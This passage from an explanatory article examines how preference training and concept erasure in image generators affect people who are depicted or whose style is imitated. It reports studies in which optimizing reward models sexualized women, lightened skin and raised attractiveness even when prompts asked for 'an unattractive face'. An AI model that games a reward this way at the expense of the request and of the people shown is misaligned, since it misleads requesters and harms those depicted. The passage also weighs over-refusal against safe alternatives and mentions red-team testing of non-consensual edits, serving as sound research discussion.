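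−log σ( β [ log(*p*(*w*) ÷ *p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*) ÷ *p*₀(*l*)) ] )

where *p* is the new model's probability, *p*₀ is the original's, and σ(*z*) is short for 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)). In the example with β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.31 when the generator makes A 73% of the time, just as it did for the reward model. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of small steps, which makes these probabilities impractical to compute. Diffusion-DPO, the version for image generators, therefore compares how accurately the new and original models remove noise from the winner and the loser.

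These formulas include the request, the images, somebody's choice and sometimes the original model, but no term for the person in the picture. The β term keeps the new model close to the original, so it helps the colleague only as much as the original already did. Training can still reflect her interests indirectly if the people choosing between images favor ones that respect them. A developer could also collect pairs in which the safer picture is preferred, or add a term for harm.

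### What the raters had to judge

Professional image raters follow instructions that differ between datasets. The HPD series began with users' choices on Discord, a chat platform. For the second version, described in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), ChatGPT cleaned up many of the prompts before trained annotators ranked the images. *HPSv3* (2025) added 1.17 million comparisons on which the annotators largely agreed. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) used a model, GPT-4 Vision, instead of human raters to build the VisionPrefer dataset.

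| Dataset | Who chose | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | People who had written the prompts | Which image they personally preferred |
| HPD v2 | Trained annotators | Aesthetic appeal, match with the prompt, image quality |
| HPDv3 | Trained annotators, plus Midjourney users | Aesthetics, match with the prompt, coherence |
| ImageReward | Annotators hired through a data company | Match with the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness |
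| VisionPrefer | GPT-4 Vision | Match with the prompt, fidelity, aesthetics, harmlessness |

ImageReward's annotators come closest to considering someone like the colleague. Their instructions defined a harmless image as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, which is broad enough to cover her. They were also generally supposed to rank a less toxic image above one that matched the prompt better.

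The details again point toward the requester, though. The examples of harm were pornographic, violent and prejudiced images, and images that are unpleasant to look at. When two images were harmful in different ways, annotators had to consider which was more likely to hurt the users, whom the instructions described as "the person most affected by the task in the real world". That description is usually right when someone asks for a landscape and gets a horror scene, but it is wrong for the swimsuit edit, where the coworker enjoys the picture and the colleague is the one harmed.

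VisionPrefer's definition of harmlessness also rules out privacy violations, making it the only one of these datasets whose criteria clearly include an interest that a depicted person might have. But GPT-4 Vision, like a human annotator, has only the prompt and the pictures to go on. These are enough to mark down a nude, but not to determine whether the woman in an ordinary portrait exists, let alone whether she agreed to it.

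Preference training doesn't protect imitated artists either. ImageReward and HPD v2 took many of their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) quotes HPD v2's creators as saying that around 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts contain the name Greg Rutkowski. An annotator judging whether a picture matches "a dragon by Greg Rutkowski" should give a higher mark to the better imitation. If the name stays in the prompt, a criterion that seems to be about accuracy rewards copying his style.

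### What a 2026 system rewards

Current systems often combine several reward models. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage of training for an image generator from Alibaba's Qwen team. The researchers tried the Bradley-Terry method, which learns from raters' choices between two images. They dropped it because the generator made better pictures when raters gave each image a mark from 1 to 5, covering things like lighting, texture and correct structure. They argue that a mark shows how good an image is, rather than only whether it is better than another.

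For pictures made from text, one reward model scores how well the picture matches the prompt, a second scores aesthetics, and a third scores portraits. The portrait model rewards correct anatomy, realistic skin and hair, and "facial attractiveness". For edits to an uploaded photo, one model checks whether the generator followed the instruction, and another checks whether the face still looks like the same person.

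The training program makes a group of images for each request and combines the scores like this:

A = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (*R*ₖ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ

*R*ₖ is the score from reward model *k*, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that score within the group, and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. Training makes images with a high *A* more likely. Suppose instruction-following has a weight of 0.6 and face identity 0.4. An edit that scores 1 standard deviation above the group's mean on instruction-following and 1.5 above it on face identity has *A* = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. The real weights vary with the kind of picture, and the portrait score gets more weight for portraits.

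The face-identity reward suits the birthday cartoon well, since people should be able to recognize the person on the card. In the swimsuit edit, the same two rewards would favor the picture that does exactly what the coworker asked and looks most like her. Other training or safeguards may well make Qwen refuse that request, but these rewards don't teach it to refuse, and they make her more recognizable if it does make the edit.

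In one version of the training, the generator gradually lost the ability to draw well-known celebrities and imitate particular styles. The team counted this as a loss of knowledge and changed the method to prevent it, though a film star or an illustrator might have considered it an improvement.

### Sexualized pictures that nobody requested

Preference training makes a generator better at giving requesters what they want, but it can also add things they never asked for. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a picture when a program alters it to get a higher score.

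They used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights alone and alters the random noise from which the picture starts. The program makes an image, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and starts over, 100 times in all. Each step follows this rule:

new ε = ε + η∇[*K*(ε) + λ*R*(*G*(ε, *p*), *p*)]

The generator *G* turns the noise ε and the prompt *p* into an image, and *R* is the reward model's score for that image. *K* keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise, λ weights the score, η sets the step size, and ∇ gives the direction in which the bracketed expression grows fastest. The prompt stays the same.

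The prompts were for full-body photos of people, and each specified whether the person was male or female. Most also included a race, one of 35 everyday situations (such as holding a book, eating a pizza or standing next to a fire hydrant), or both. The researchers ran them on three generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α.

They measured sexualization in two ways. A classifier sorted every image into four levels of NSFW ("not safe for work") content, and the researchers counted anything above the lowest level, neutral. They also calculated what share of the visible person was bare skin below the face:

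skin exposure = body skin ÷ (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

The second measure can pick up a change that the classifier misses, such as a sweater that turns into a tank top.

PickScore produced the largest increases on both. Averaged over the three generators, it raised the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The worst combination was PickScore with PixArt-α, which raised the flagged share by 25 points. In some examples, a clothed woman gradually loses her clothes or takes up a sexualized pose over the 100 steps, although the prompt mentions neither.

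ImageReward showed a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo, even though its annotators had considered harmlessness and been told to avoid pornographic images.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also found changes in race. They searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor, then optimized the score. After optimization with the HPS reward model, a classifier labeled 89.2% of the people who had not initially looked White as White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Optimizing with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men. In a separate test on matched photos that differed mainly in race or gender, HPS and ImageReward gave White faces the highest scores whether the text was flattering or insulting, so the shift probably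 comes from the scores themselves.

The cause of the sexualization is less certain. Pick-a-Pic's creators banned users who made NSFW images and blocked a list of phrases, but acknowledge that some such images and prompts remained. Some users probably wanted sexual pictures and picked the more revealing image. If so, PickScore learned to favor revealing images, even of a woman holding a book. Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't trace the effect back to particular choices, so this is only the most likely explanation.

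Their results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter this. They optimized the starting noise, whereas most developers use a reward model to train the generator's weights. The three generators are older, simplified models that produce a picture in one step, and they may have their own biases. The classifier reflects someone's judgment of what is unsuitable, and all the people in the pictures were synthetic.

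### Why an earlier test found a smaller effect

Two years earlier, Li and colleagues had trained the weights. They introduced Diffusion-KTO, which is similar to Diffusion-DPO but learns from separate likes and dislikes and needs no pairs. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic and ran a safety check on the results, including images from a model trained with Diffusion-DPO on the same data:

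| Share of images flagged as NSFW | Pick-a-Pic prompts | HPS v2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| After Diffusion-KTO | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| After Diffusion-DPO | 5.8% | 1.3% |

Li and colleagues call this a marginal increase. If they made one image for each of the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the increase is five images with KTO and seven with DPO, which could be chance. Still, both methods raised the share on both sets of prompts.

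Several differences could explain why PickScore's effect on women was more than ten times as large. ReNO optimizes one picture at a time until its score is very high, while Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO make a milder change to everything the model can draw and penalize it for moving far from the original. The prompts also differed. Many Pick-a-Pic users asked for things like sneakers, a ruined forest or a melting ice cream cone, where there is no person to undress, while Abdel Magid and colleagues asked only for full-body images of people.

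The two studies also used different classifiers, and Abdel Magid and colleagues counted even low levels of NSFW content. Li and colleagues didn't report results for women and men separately, so their average could hide a larger effect on women. Another possible explanation is that ReNO exploits mistakes that PickScore makes but that aren't in its training data. Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO would avoid this because they use no separate reward model.

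Neither number is a good estimate for a generator released in 2026. The earlier study's method is closer to how developers train, while the later study better reflects what happens under strong pressure to raise a score. Finding out which of these differences matters most would require training the weights of a recent model and testing it on the full-body prompts with the same classifier.

### Attractive faces score higher

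Raters can skew the scores without wanting anything sexual. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that a computer had made every face, though half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the images by quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterward they rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

The researchers then compared only the rankings of the two real photos in each set, since differences in generation quality couldn't explain a preference between them. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher under both instructions, and the effect was stronger when the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have adjusted those ratings to fit their earlier choices.

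To see whether reward models had picked up the same habit, Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity photos and used software to change one of 40 features at a time, such as paler skin, a rounder chin or a more attractive face overall. This gave them 16,000 edited faces. They then checked how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of each edit:

| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among 40 features |
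|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Two scoring models that don't learn from choices between generated images showed no such pattern. ImageReward's scores were no longer linked to attractiveness when the researchers gave it a detailed caption for each face. This may be because its annotators' instructions emphasized personal taste the least, but five reward models are too few to be sure. An edit can also change more than the intended feature. However, HPSv3's scores still had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on unedited photos, so such changes can't fully explain the pattern.

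The bias carries over into what generators produce. When the researchers trained two older models to score higher, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. They also used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score of PixArt-α's images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". PixArt-α followed this prompt well at first, and its faces averaged 0.15 on a predicted attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but here the score rose as the faces stopped matching it. In this case the training fails the requester too, because an author who needs a plain, tired detective for a book cover gets an attractive one.

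Public rankings of generators have the same weakness, because they also depend on people choosing between two pictures. In a simulated ranking, attractive generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of less attractive real photographs, which means they won roughly two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, though the gap in attractiveness was smaller, they barely came out ahead. A company that wants to rank high therefore has a reason to make everyone in its pictures better looking.

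Mannering and colleagues looked at two remedies. One is to ask raters about image quality and leave taste out of it, which weakened the bias in their study but didn't remove it. The other corrects the scores afterward. For a score *S* and a predicted attractiveness *A*, the corrected score is

*Ŝ* = *S* + β₀*A* + β₁

and a program chooses β₀ and β₁ to make this as small as possible:

(*S* − *Ŝ*)² + λ × I(*A*; *Ŝ*)

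The first part keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The researchers tried this with four reward models on images from five generators. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09, and it ended at 0.11 or lower for every combination of reward model and generator.

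The correction takes little work, but it needs a second model to judge how attractive a face is, and that model learned from somebody's ratings of real people. The researchers tested only the scores, so it is not yet known whether a generator trained on corrected scores would draw more ordinary faces.

### When the face belongs to someone

If a generator removes the jacket from an invented woman at a fire hydrant, the picture may add to a general habit of sexualizing women, but it doesn't show any particular woman. The same drift in a picture of the colleague would sexualize a real person, who might have to explain the picture to her boss. Neither study directly measured this drift in pictures of real people. The closest evidence is the test with celebrity photos, in which all five reward models tended to score a face higher once software had made it more attractive, though this tendency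 was weakest in ImageReward.

Suppose the coworker uploads the staff-lunch photo and asks for a realistic portrait for her birthday card. The provider makes eight versions and shows him the one with the highest score. If the reward model has the biases described above, that version may well have smoother skin, a younger face and a lower neckline than the photo. He didn't choose these changes, and he may not notice them, particularly if he finds the picture better without knowing why. Some colleagues would be pleased with such a portrait, but others would conclude that he had asked for a sexier or whiter version of them.

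PickScore can't catch such a change because it scores a picture against the text of the request, not against the original photo. Qwen's face-identity reward compares the picture with the original, so it should resist changes to the face, but it doesn't check the body. A generator trained this way could keep her face unchanged and still alter her clothes or figure, which would be worse for her than if the whole picture had changed and nobody could recognize her. Qwen's reward for following instructions may limit this, since changing her clothes unasked makes for a poor edit, but that depends on whether raters notice and mind.

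A developer could test for this fairly easily by using photos of people who agree to take part and giving the same harmless requests to the generator before and after preference training. The people in the photos could then say which images of themselves they prefer. Their answers would show how far their preferences differ from the requester's, which data like Pick-a-Pic can't reveal.

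## How is a generator trained not to harm the people it depicts or imitates?

Preference data mostly records what requesters like, so a developer who wants to protect the colleague or the illustrator has to train for that separately. Before training, the developer can choose which pictures to include in the training data. Afterward, the developer can erase a person or a style from the model, train it on pairs of pictures in which the safer one is marked as preferred, or train it to respond to a harmful request with a harmless picture.

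### Leaving pictures out

Removing explicit images from a model's training data can reduce the nudity it generates without eliminating it. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered this way, at great expense. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the older model's images and 417 of the newer one's, a drop of about half. Users also complained that the pictures had become worse in other ways.

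No filter catches every explicit image, and a model can also combine things it learned separately. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) write in *eval-unlearn* that retraining on cleaned-up data often fails partly because of this ability, which also lets a generator draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen one. If the training data contains clothed portraits of a film star and lawful nudes of other people, every picture may be harmless, yet the model has learned both parts of a non-consensual intimate image of the star.

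To prevent this by filtering alone, a developer would have to remove either all nudity or all people from the training images. Removing all nudity would also remove life drawing and much of the history of painting. OpenAI removed people for the public version of GLIDE, an early generator. This protects everyone who might be depicted, but such a model can't draw a birthday card with the colleague on it.

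To protect an artist from imitation, the developer can delete either her name or her work from the training data. If the developer deletes an illustrator's name from the captions, the model still learns her thick outlines and pale washes but doesn't link them to her name. A request that names her then fails, though a good description of her style may succeed. Deleting her pictures protects her more, but copies that other people posted without credit are hard to find.

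Filters can also remove images unintentionally. When OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6%, probably because more of the sexual images showed women. OpenAI corrected the balance by giving the remaining images different weights.

The main practical problem is that retraining a model takes too much computing time to repeat whenever another illustrator objects. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took about 150,000 hours of processor time, or 17 years on a single chip.

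### Erasing a single name

Concept erasure changes a finished model instead. Gandikota and colleagues called their 2023 method Erased Stable Diffusion. It aims to make each picture less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the unwanted concept:

new probability of *x* ∝ *P*₀(*x*) ÷ *P*₀(*c* | *x*)^η

Here *P*₀(*x*) is the original model's probability of producing picture *x*, *P*₀(*c* | *x*) is the probability that *x* shows the concept *c*, and η sets the strength. For example, if *c* is "Van Gogh" and two pictures were equally likely at first, but *P*₀(*c* | *x*) is 80% for one and 1% for the other, then with η = 1 the first becomes 80 times less likely than the second.

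A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities directly, but its noise predictions indicate which changes would make a picture more probable. In those terms, dividing by a probability becomes subtracting a prediction, which gives the training objective:

ε(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) ← ε₀(*x*ₜ, *t*) − η [ ε₀(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − ε₀(*x*ₜ, *t*) ]

*x*ₜ is a half-finished picture at step *t*. ε₀ is the noise the original model predicts in it, with or without the name *c* in the request, so the bracket is the difference the name makes to that prediction. ε is the prediction of the copy being trained, and the arrow means that the copy learns to match the right-hand side.

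Suppose that at one point in the picture, the original predicts 0.2 without a name and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". The name adds 0.3. With η = 1, the copy learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 when given the name, so the name now shifts the prediction away from Van Gogh by the same amount it used to shift it toward him. With η = 3, the target is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.

The developer needs no paintings for this training because the model makes its own half-finished examples. 1,000 small updates are enough. But the training doesn't protect the colleague, whose name the model never learned.

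The developer also has to choose which weights to change. Changing those in the cross-attention layers, where the words of a request influence the picture, has an effect mainly when the request includes the name of what is being erased. This removes Van Gogh's style when someone asks for him and leaves most other painters' styles intact. Changing the other weights has an effect whatever the wording. Gandikota and colleagues recommend this for nudity, because a model can produce it even when the request doesn't mention it.

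They tested the narrower version on five modern styles, including that of Kelly McKernan, one of the artists suing Stability AI. Thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and one more picture, then rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the same artist had made it. Real works by the artist averaged 3.85. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). After erasure, the imitations averaged 1.12, a large drop, though the group was small.

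For nudity they used the broader version and tried three strengths:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest to the strongest setting removes about half of the remaining nudity, but it makes the model much worse at drawing things like churches and golf balls.

### Erasing a hundred names at once

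A provider with an opt-out list needs to erase many people, and training again for each one gradually damages the model. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a single calculation. They look for a matrix *W* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (names to erase) ‖*Wc* − *v*‖² + Σ (names to keep) ‖*Wc* − *W*₀*c*‖²

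*c* is the list of numbers that represents a name, and *W*₀ is the original matrix, which turns those numbers into a signal for the part of the model that draws. For a name on the erase list, *v* is the signal of something blander, such as the word "art". The first sum is small when erased names give that bland signal, and the second is small when the other names give the same signal as before. As with fitting a straight line to points on a graph, a formula gives the best answer directly:

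*W* = (Σ*ₑ* *vc*ᵀ + Σ*ₖ* *W*₀*cc*ᵀ) (Σ*ₑ* *cc*ᵀ + Σ*ₖ* *cc*ᵀ)⁻¹

with *e* for the names to erase and *k* for the names to keep. The edit takes less than a minute.

A simplified example shows why erasing one name also affects similar names. Suppose each name were one number, and an erased name and a kept name both had *c* = 1. The original matrix is 2, so both give a signal of 2. The developer wants 0 for the erased name and 2 for the kept one. The best compromise is *W* = 1, which leaves both people only half recognizable. Real names consist of hundreds of numbers and mostly don't interfere with each other, but similar ones still overlap.

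The overlaps add up as the list grows. In the table, text match shows how well pictures of ordinary scenes fit their captions (higher is better), and the image error measures how far such pictures are from real photos as a group (lower is better):

| Artists erased | Text match | Image error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

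Even the limit of 100 depends on protecting a long list of other artists. Gandikota and colleagues protected 900 while erasing 100. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the same method on 100 artists from a pool of only 200, and the image error rose to 77.7. The shorter list of protected artists probably explains most of the difference.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a later method called EMCID can make more than 1,000 edits at once. That is still far fewer than the 4,700 artists on the list that Midjourney allegedly promoted.

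### Forgetting Bill Clinton but not Bill Murray

Lu and colleagues developed MACE, a method for erasing a celebrity from an image generator without damaging its images of other people who share part of the name. A name affects how the model represents the words around it. In "a photo of Bill Clinton walking", the representation of "walking" also carries some information about Clinton, which can be enough for the model to depict him even after the developer has dealt with the name itself. MACE therefore first adjusts the model so that it processes the surrounding words as it would in a sentence about nobody in particular.

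It then trains a small LoRA add-on for each name, which weakens the name's influence on the parts of the picture where the person appears. This training concentrates on the later steps of generation because in the early steps the face is still vague enough to become anyone's, including Bill Murray's, and changing those steps would degrade pictures of him too. A final calculation merges the add-ons into one model.

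Lu and colleagues edited an image generator to erase 100 celebrities while keeping 100 others. Face-recognition software recognized the erased celebrities in 96.5% of pictures before the edit and 4.3% afterward. Recognition of the celebrities they wanted to keep fell from 93.9% to 84.6%, and to 61.8% in a version that didn't concentrate on the later steps.

Erasing one person from a model can also damage pictures of people with different names. In one example from *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026), erasing George W. Bush damaged pictures of Tony Blair but not of Arnold Schwarzenegger. All three held office at the same time, so that overlap alone doesn't explain the difference, and a single example can't establish the cause. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes such damage to a general face template that all celebrities share in the model. Its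 method tries to separate the person from the template. When it erased Bruce Lee, pictures of Tom Cruise changed less than half as much as with an earlier method.

### Forgetting Van Gogh but not Cézanne

Styles are harder to separate than faces, because painters borrow from each other. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased 15 artists one at a time with five methods, then asked each model for similar artists. After erasing Van Gogh, for instance, they asked for Cézanne. An automated classifier judged whether each picture still showed the style requested:

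| Method | Erased artist still recognized | Similar artists still recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% |

The order is the same in both columns, so every method that erased the target more thoroughly also did more damage nearby. Amara and colleagues concluded that these methods weren't ready for real products. How much the damage matters depends on who the neighbors are. If the neighbor is Cézanne, a requester who wants his style loses something and nobody gains, but another working illustrator may be glad that the model can no longer imitate her.

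Erasing one concept can also damage a model's ability to draw ordinary objects. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, from image generators. Several of the resulting models could no longer draw a banana, and one drew bananas in the wrong color.

### Where erasure stands

Moon and colleagues also compared seven methods on different kinds of concepts, with 10,000 prompts for each concept. The figures show how often the unwanted concept still appeared:

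| Concept | Original model | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Artists' styles | 63.8% | 3.8% | 41.3% |
| Sexual or violent content | 64.7% | 27.2% | 60.3% |

Unified Concept Editing was the best method for erasing celebrities and the worst for erasing sexual or violent content. An edit tied to particular words works for a celebrity, who has one name, but it misses most of the ways people can ask for a sexual picture. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found a similar pattern outside sexual content, where names were usually easy to erase but everyday words such as "cat" and "dog" were sometimes hard.

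Erasure works best on the names of famous people, who often have lawyers and agents to protect them too. It is least effective on nudity, even though that is what the colleague most needs removed from the model.

Most of this evidence comes from old models. Mansi and colleagues released a common test for twelve methods in September 2026, and it runs almost entirely on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. Many older methods don't work on newer generators, which have a different internal structure. *TEA* compares its method with only two others on Stable Diffusion 3.5, because most training-based methods didn't apply.

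Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) designed a method for these newer models in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. All of the models pass the text through a narrow layer before drawing begins. Kumar and colleagues replace that layer with a copy that splits the text's meaning into thousands of separate features, only 32 of which are active for any word. To erase Van Gogh, they find the features that his name activates and make them behave as if the prompt were empty. Preparing the copy takes ten minutes to two hours, depending on the model, and each erasure then takes about a second. When the researchers removed ten styles one after another, older methods got much worse, but this one declined only slightly.

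On FLUX.1-dev, a large open-weight model from the German company Black Forest Labs, the method cut nudity detections from 605 to 153. Unified Concept Editing cut them to 173, so the method's advantage on this model is modest.

Kumar and colleagues report that their method removed the requested style in 88.6% of FLUX pictures, compared with 67.4% for Unified Concept Editing. But their classifier recognized the style in only 31.8% of pictures from the unmodified model. By that measure, about 68% of the pictures lacked the style before any erasure, so Unified Concept Editing had no effect. The new method's effect is clearer on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where recognition fell from 62.1% to 30.4%. Van Gogh was the only individual artist among the ten styles tested, so the results don't show how well the method would protect a living illustrator.

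Researchers have also found that erased concepts can often be recovered, whatever method was used to erase them. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not get around their edit even if they had the weights, but this turned out to be too optimistic. Erasure has to happen before release, because if a developer publishes a model and erases the illustrator's style only from the next version, the original stays on people's computers.

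### Letting the safer picture win

Erasure requires a list of concepts to remove, while safety preference training lets a developer teach a broader distinction by example. The developer usually uses Diffusion-DPO but labels the safe image in each pair as the preferred one, even if it ignores part of the request.

SafetyDPO, introduced in late 2024, doesn't need people to choose between pictures. A language model writes harmful prompts and a harmless counterpart for each, and an image generator makes a picture from every prompt. The researchers then train the generator on each harmful prompt with the harmless picture marked as the better of the two. They train a separate LoRA add-on for each kind of harm, such as violence or sexual content, and then merge the add-ons. They report that this removed seven times as many harmful concepts as earlier methods.

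Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) built the DETONATE dataset, described in *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*, from about 25,000 hateful posts that people had written about race, gender or disability. They used the posts as prompts for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, with ten pictures for each prompt. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, judged whether hatred was visible in it, and two people made the same judgments as a check. Machine and human judgments agreed closely, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The dataset contains about 100,000 pairs of pictures, each with a preferred picture that is not hateful and a rejected one that is.

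Prasad and colleagues also changed the training formula. Standard DPO uses only how likely the model is to produce each picture. Their version also compares how closely each picture's meaning matches the prompt's, so that what the model learns from one prompt carries over to similar ones. In their examples, the trained model produces respectful pictures for hateful prompts where Diffusion-DPO doesn't, and its internal representations of hateful and non-hateful pictures end up further apart. The researchers picked these examples themselves, so they are weak evidence of how often the method works.

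Such training can have side effects that don't show in the labels. Lamba and colleagues note that tuning a generator toward one goal can make its pictures less faithful or less varied, and that a model used as a judge passes on its biases. In DETONATE, a picture wins if it contains no visible hatred. If a prompt insults a man in a wheelchair, a respectful portrait of him should win, but so could a picture with no wheelchair in it. A generator that learned from many pairs in which the winning picture left out the wheelchair might stop drawing disabled people.

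Neither dataset deals with likeness. The people in DETONATE's pictures represent groups, and SafetyDPO's harmful prompts describe kinds of content. A developer could build the missing pairs from photos that volunteers provide. The request would be to show a volunteer in a swimsuit, the rejected picture would do so, and the preferred one would show her still wearing her jacket. Training on such pairs might well teach a generator not to undress people in uploaded photos.

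### Offering a safe version instead of a refusal

If the jacket picture wins, the requester still gets a picture. OpenAI has developed this idea into a method called safe completion, first for text. Training for refusals makes the model sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Safe completion judges the answer instead, and rewards the most helpful one that stays within the rules. In OpenAI's 2025 paper on the method, the reward is a product:

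reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the coworker asks for the colleague in a swimsuit at the beach. The scores here are invented, but they show how the rule works:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture he asked for | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The colleague at the beach in her jacket | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. If they were added, the picture he asked for would score 1, almost as much as the 1.1 for a refusal.

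OpenAI uses the method for the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, in which the model reasons about a request before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, and in tests it produced far fewer forbidden pictures than the ordinary mode. OpenAI doesn't explain in the system card how it scored helpfulness and safety for pictures.

For the requester, a safe version is usually better than a refusal. Someone who wants a portrait in the illustrator's style could get a watercolor in a different style and may be just as happy. Offering a safe version also reduces over-refusal, since the model no longer has to reject a whole request because of one detail.

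The depicted person benefits less than the reward suggests. The image of the colleague at the beach in her jacket still realistically shows her in a place where she never was, and it exists because a coworker tried to use the generator to undress her. Showing an invented woman instead would protect her better, though the coworker would find the image less helpful. The generator should also tell the user what it changed. A teacher who asks for a historical scene and gets a milder one may not notice and may show it to a class as accurate.

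### What the makers of FLUX report

This problem is difficult for Black Forest Labs because it publishes the weights of some of its models, so it can't rely on checks that run on its own servers. One of these models, FLUX.1 Kontext, edits uploaded photos, which is what the coworker wants to do with the staff-lunch picture.

In the model card, the company describes several of these methods. It filtered sexual and other unsafe material out of the data before the main training. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds, with the stated aim of preventing non-consensual intimate images made from a text request or an uploaded photo. Outside testers tried to produce such images with successive versions, and the company approved the release after a final round of testing. For FLUX.2, which can combine several uploaded pictures, the testing also covered requests with more than one.

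Black Forest Labs says the released models resisted these attempts better than comparable open-weight models. It gives no failure rates in the model cards, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference is. Still, testing edits of uploaded photos matters more to private people than most of the academic work on erasure, which starts from a person's name.

### What the weights can't learn

A generator receives the same photo and prompt whether the coworker asks for the swimsuit edit or the colleague in the photo does, perhaps to see how a swimsuit would look on her before she buys it.

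Filtering can keep nudes out of the training data, erasure can remove a name, and preference pairs can teach a model to leave clothes on. None of these methods can teach a model to tell whether the person in a photo agreed to the edit. If a developer labeled thousands of photos by whether that person had agreed, identical examples would carry opposite labels, and the model could learn only which label was more common or which mistake the developer considered worse.

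For sexual pictures, that is enough for a reasonable rule. In the study of Grok's public conversations, users claimed to be the person shown in 57 of the 1,526 confirmed fakes. If all 57 told the truth and nobody else had permission, a model that refused all 1,526 requests would have been wrong less than 4% of the time. A model that refused every birthday cartoon would probably be wrong most of the time, since most people don't mind being shown in one, and it would annoy thousands of people to protect a few.

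Erasing the illustrator's name from a model causes the same difficulty. The model no longer imitates her work for strangers who want it for free, for her publisher, who has paid for a license, or for the illustrator herself, who might like help with the forty foxes she still has to draw for her next book. To tell these users apart, a provider needs information that isn't in the picture or the prompt, such as proof of who owns the account.

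## How can a user's preference and another person's interest be weighed in one system?

A generator can't detect whether the colleague agreed to a swimsuit edit. A developer who wants to protect her must therefore estimate how much harm a picture would do and decide how that estimate affects what the coworker requesting it gets. The system can subtract the estimated harm from the reward, keep it under a cap, or rule out certain pictures before scoring anything.

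An invented example shows how the choice matters. The coworker uploads the staff-lunch photo and asks for a swimsuit, and the system can respond in three ways. *R* is the predicted reward, meaning how much he will like the response, and *H* is the estimated harm to the colleague:

| Response | *R* | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Image A: the colleague in a swimsuit | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Image B: the colleague in her jacket at the beach | 0.6 | 0.1 |
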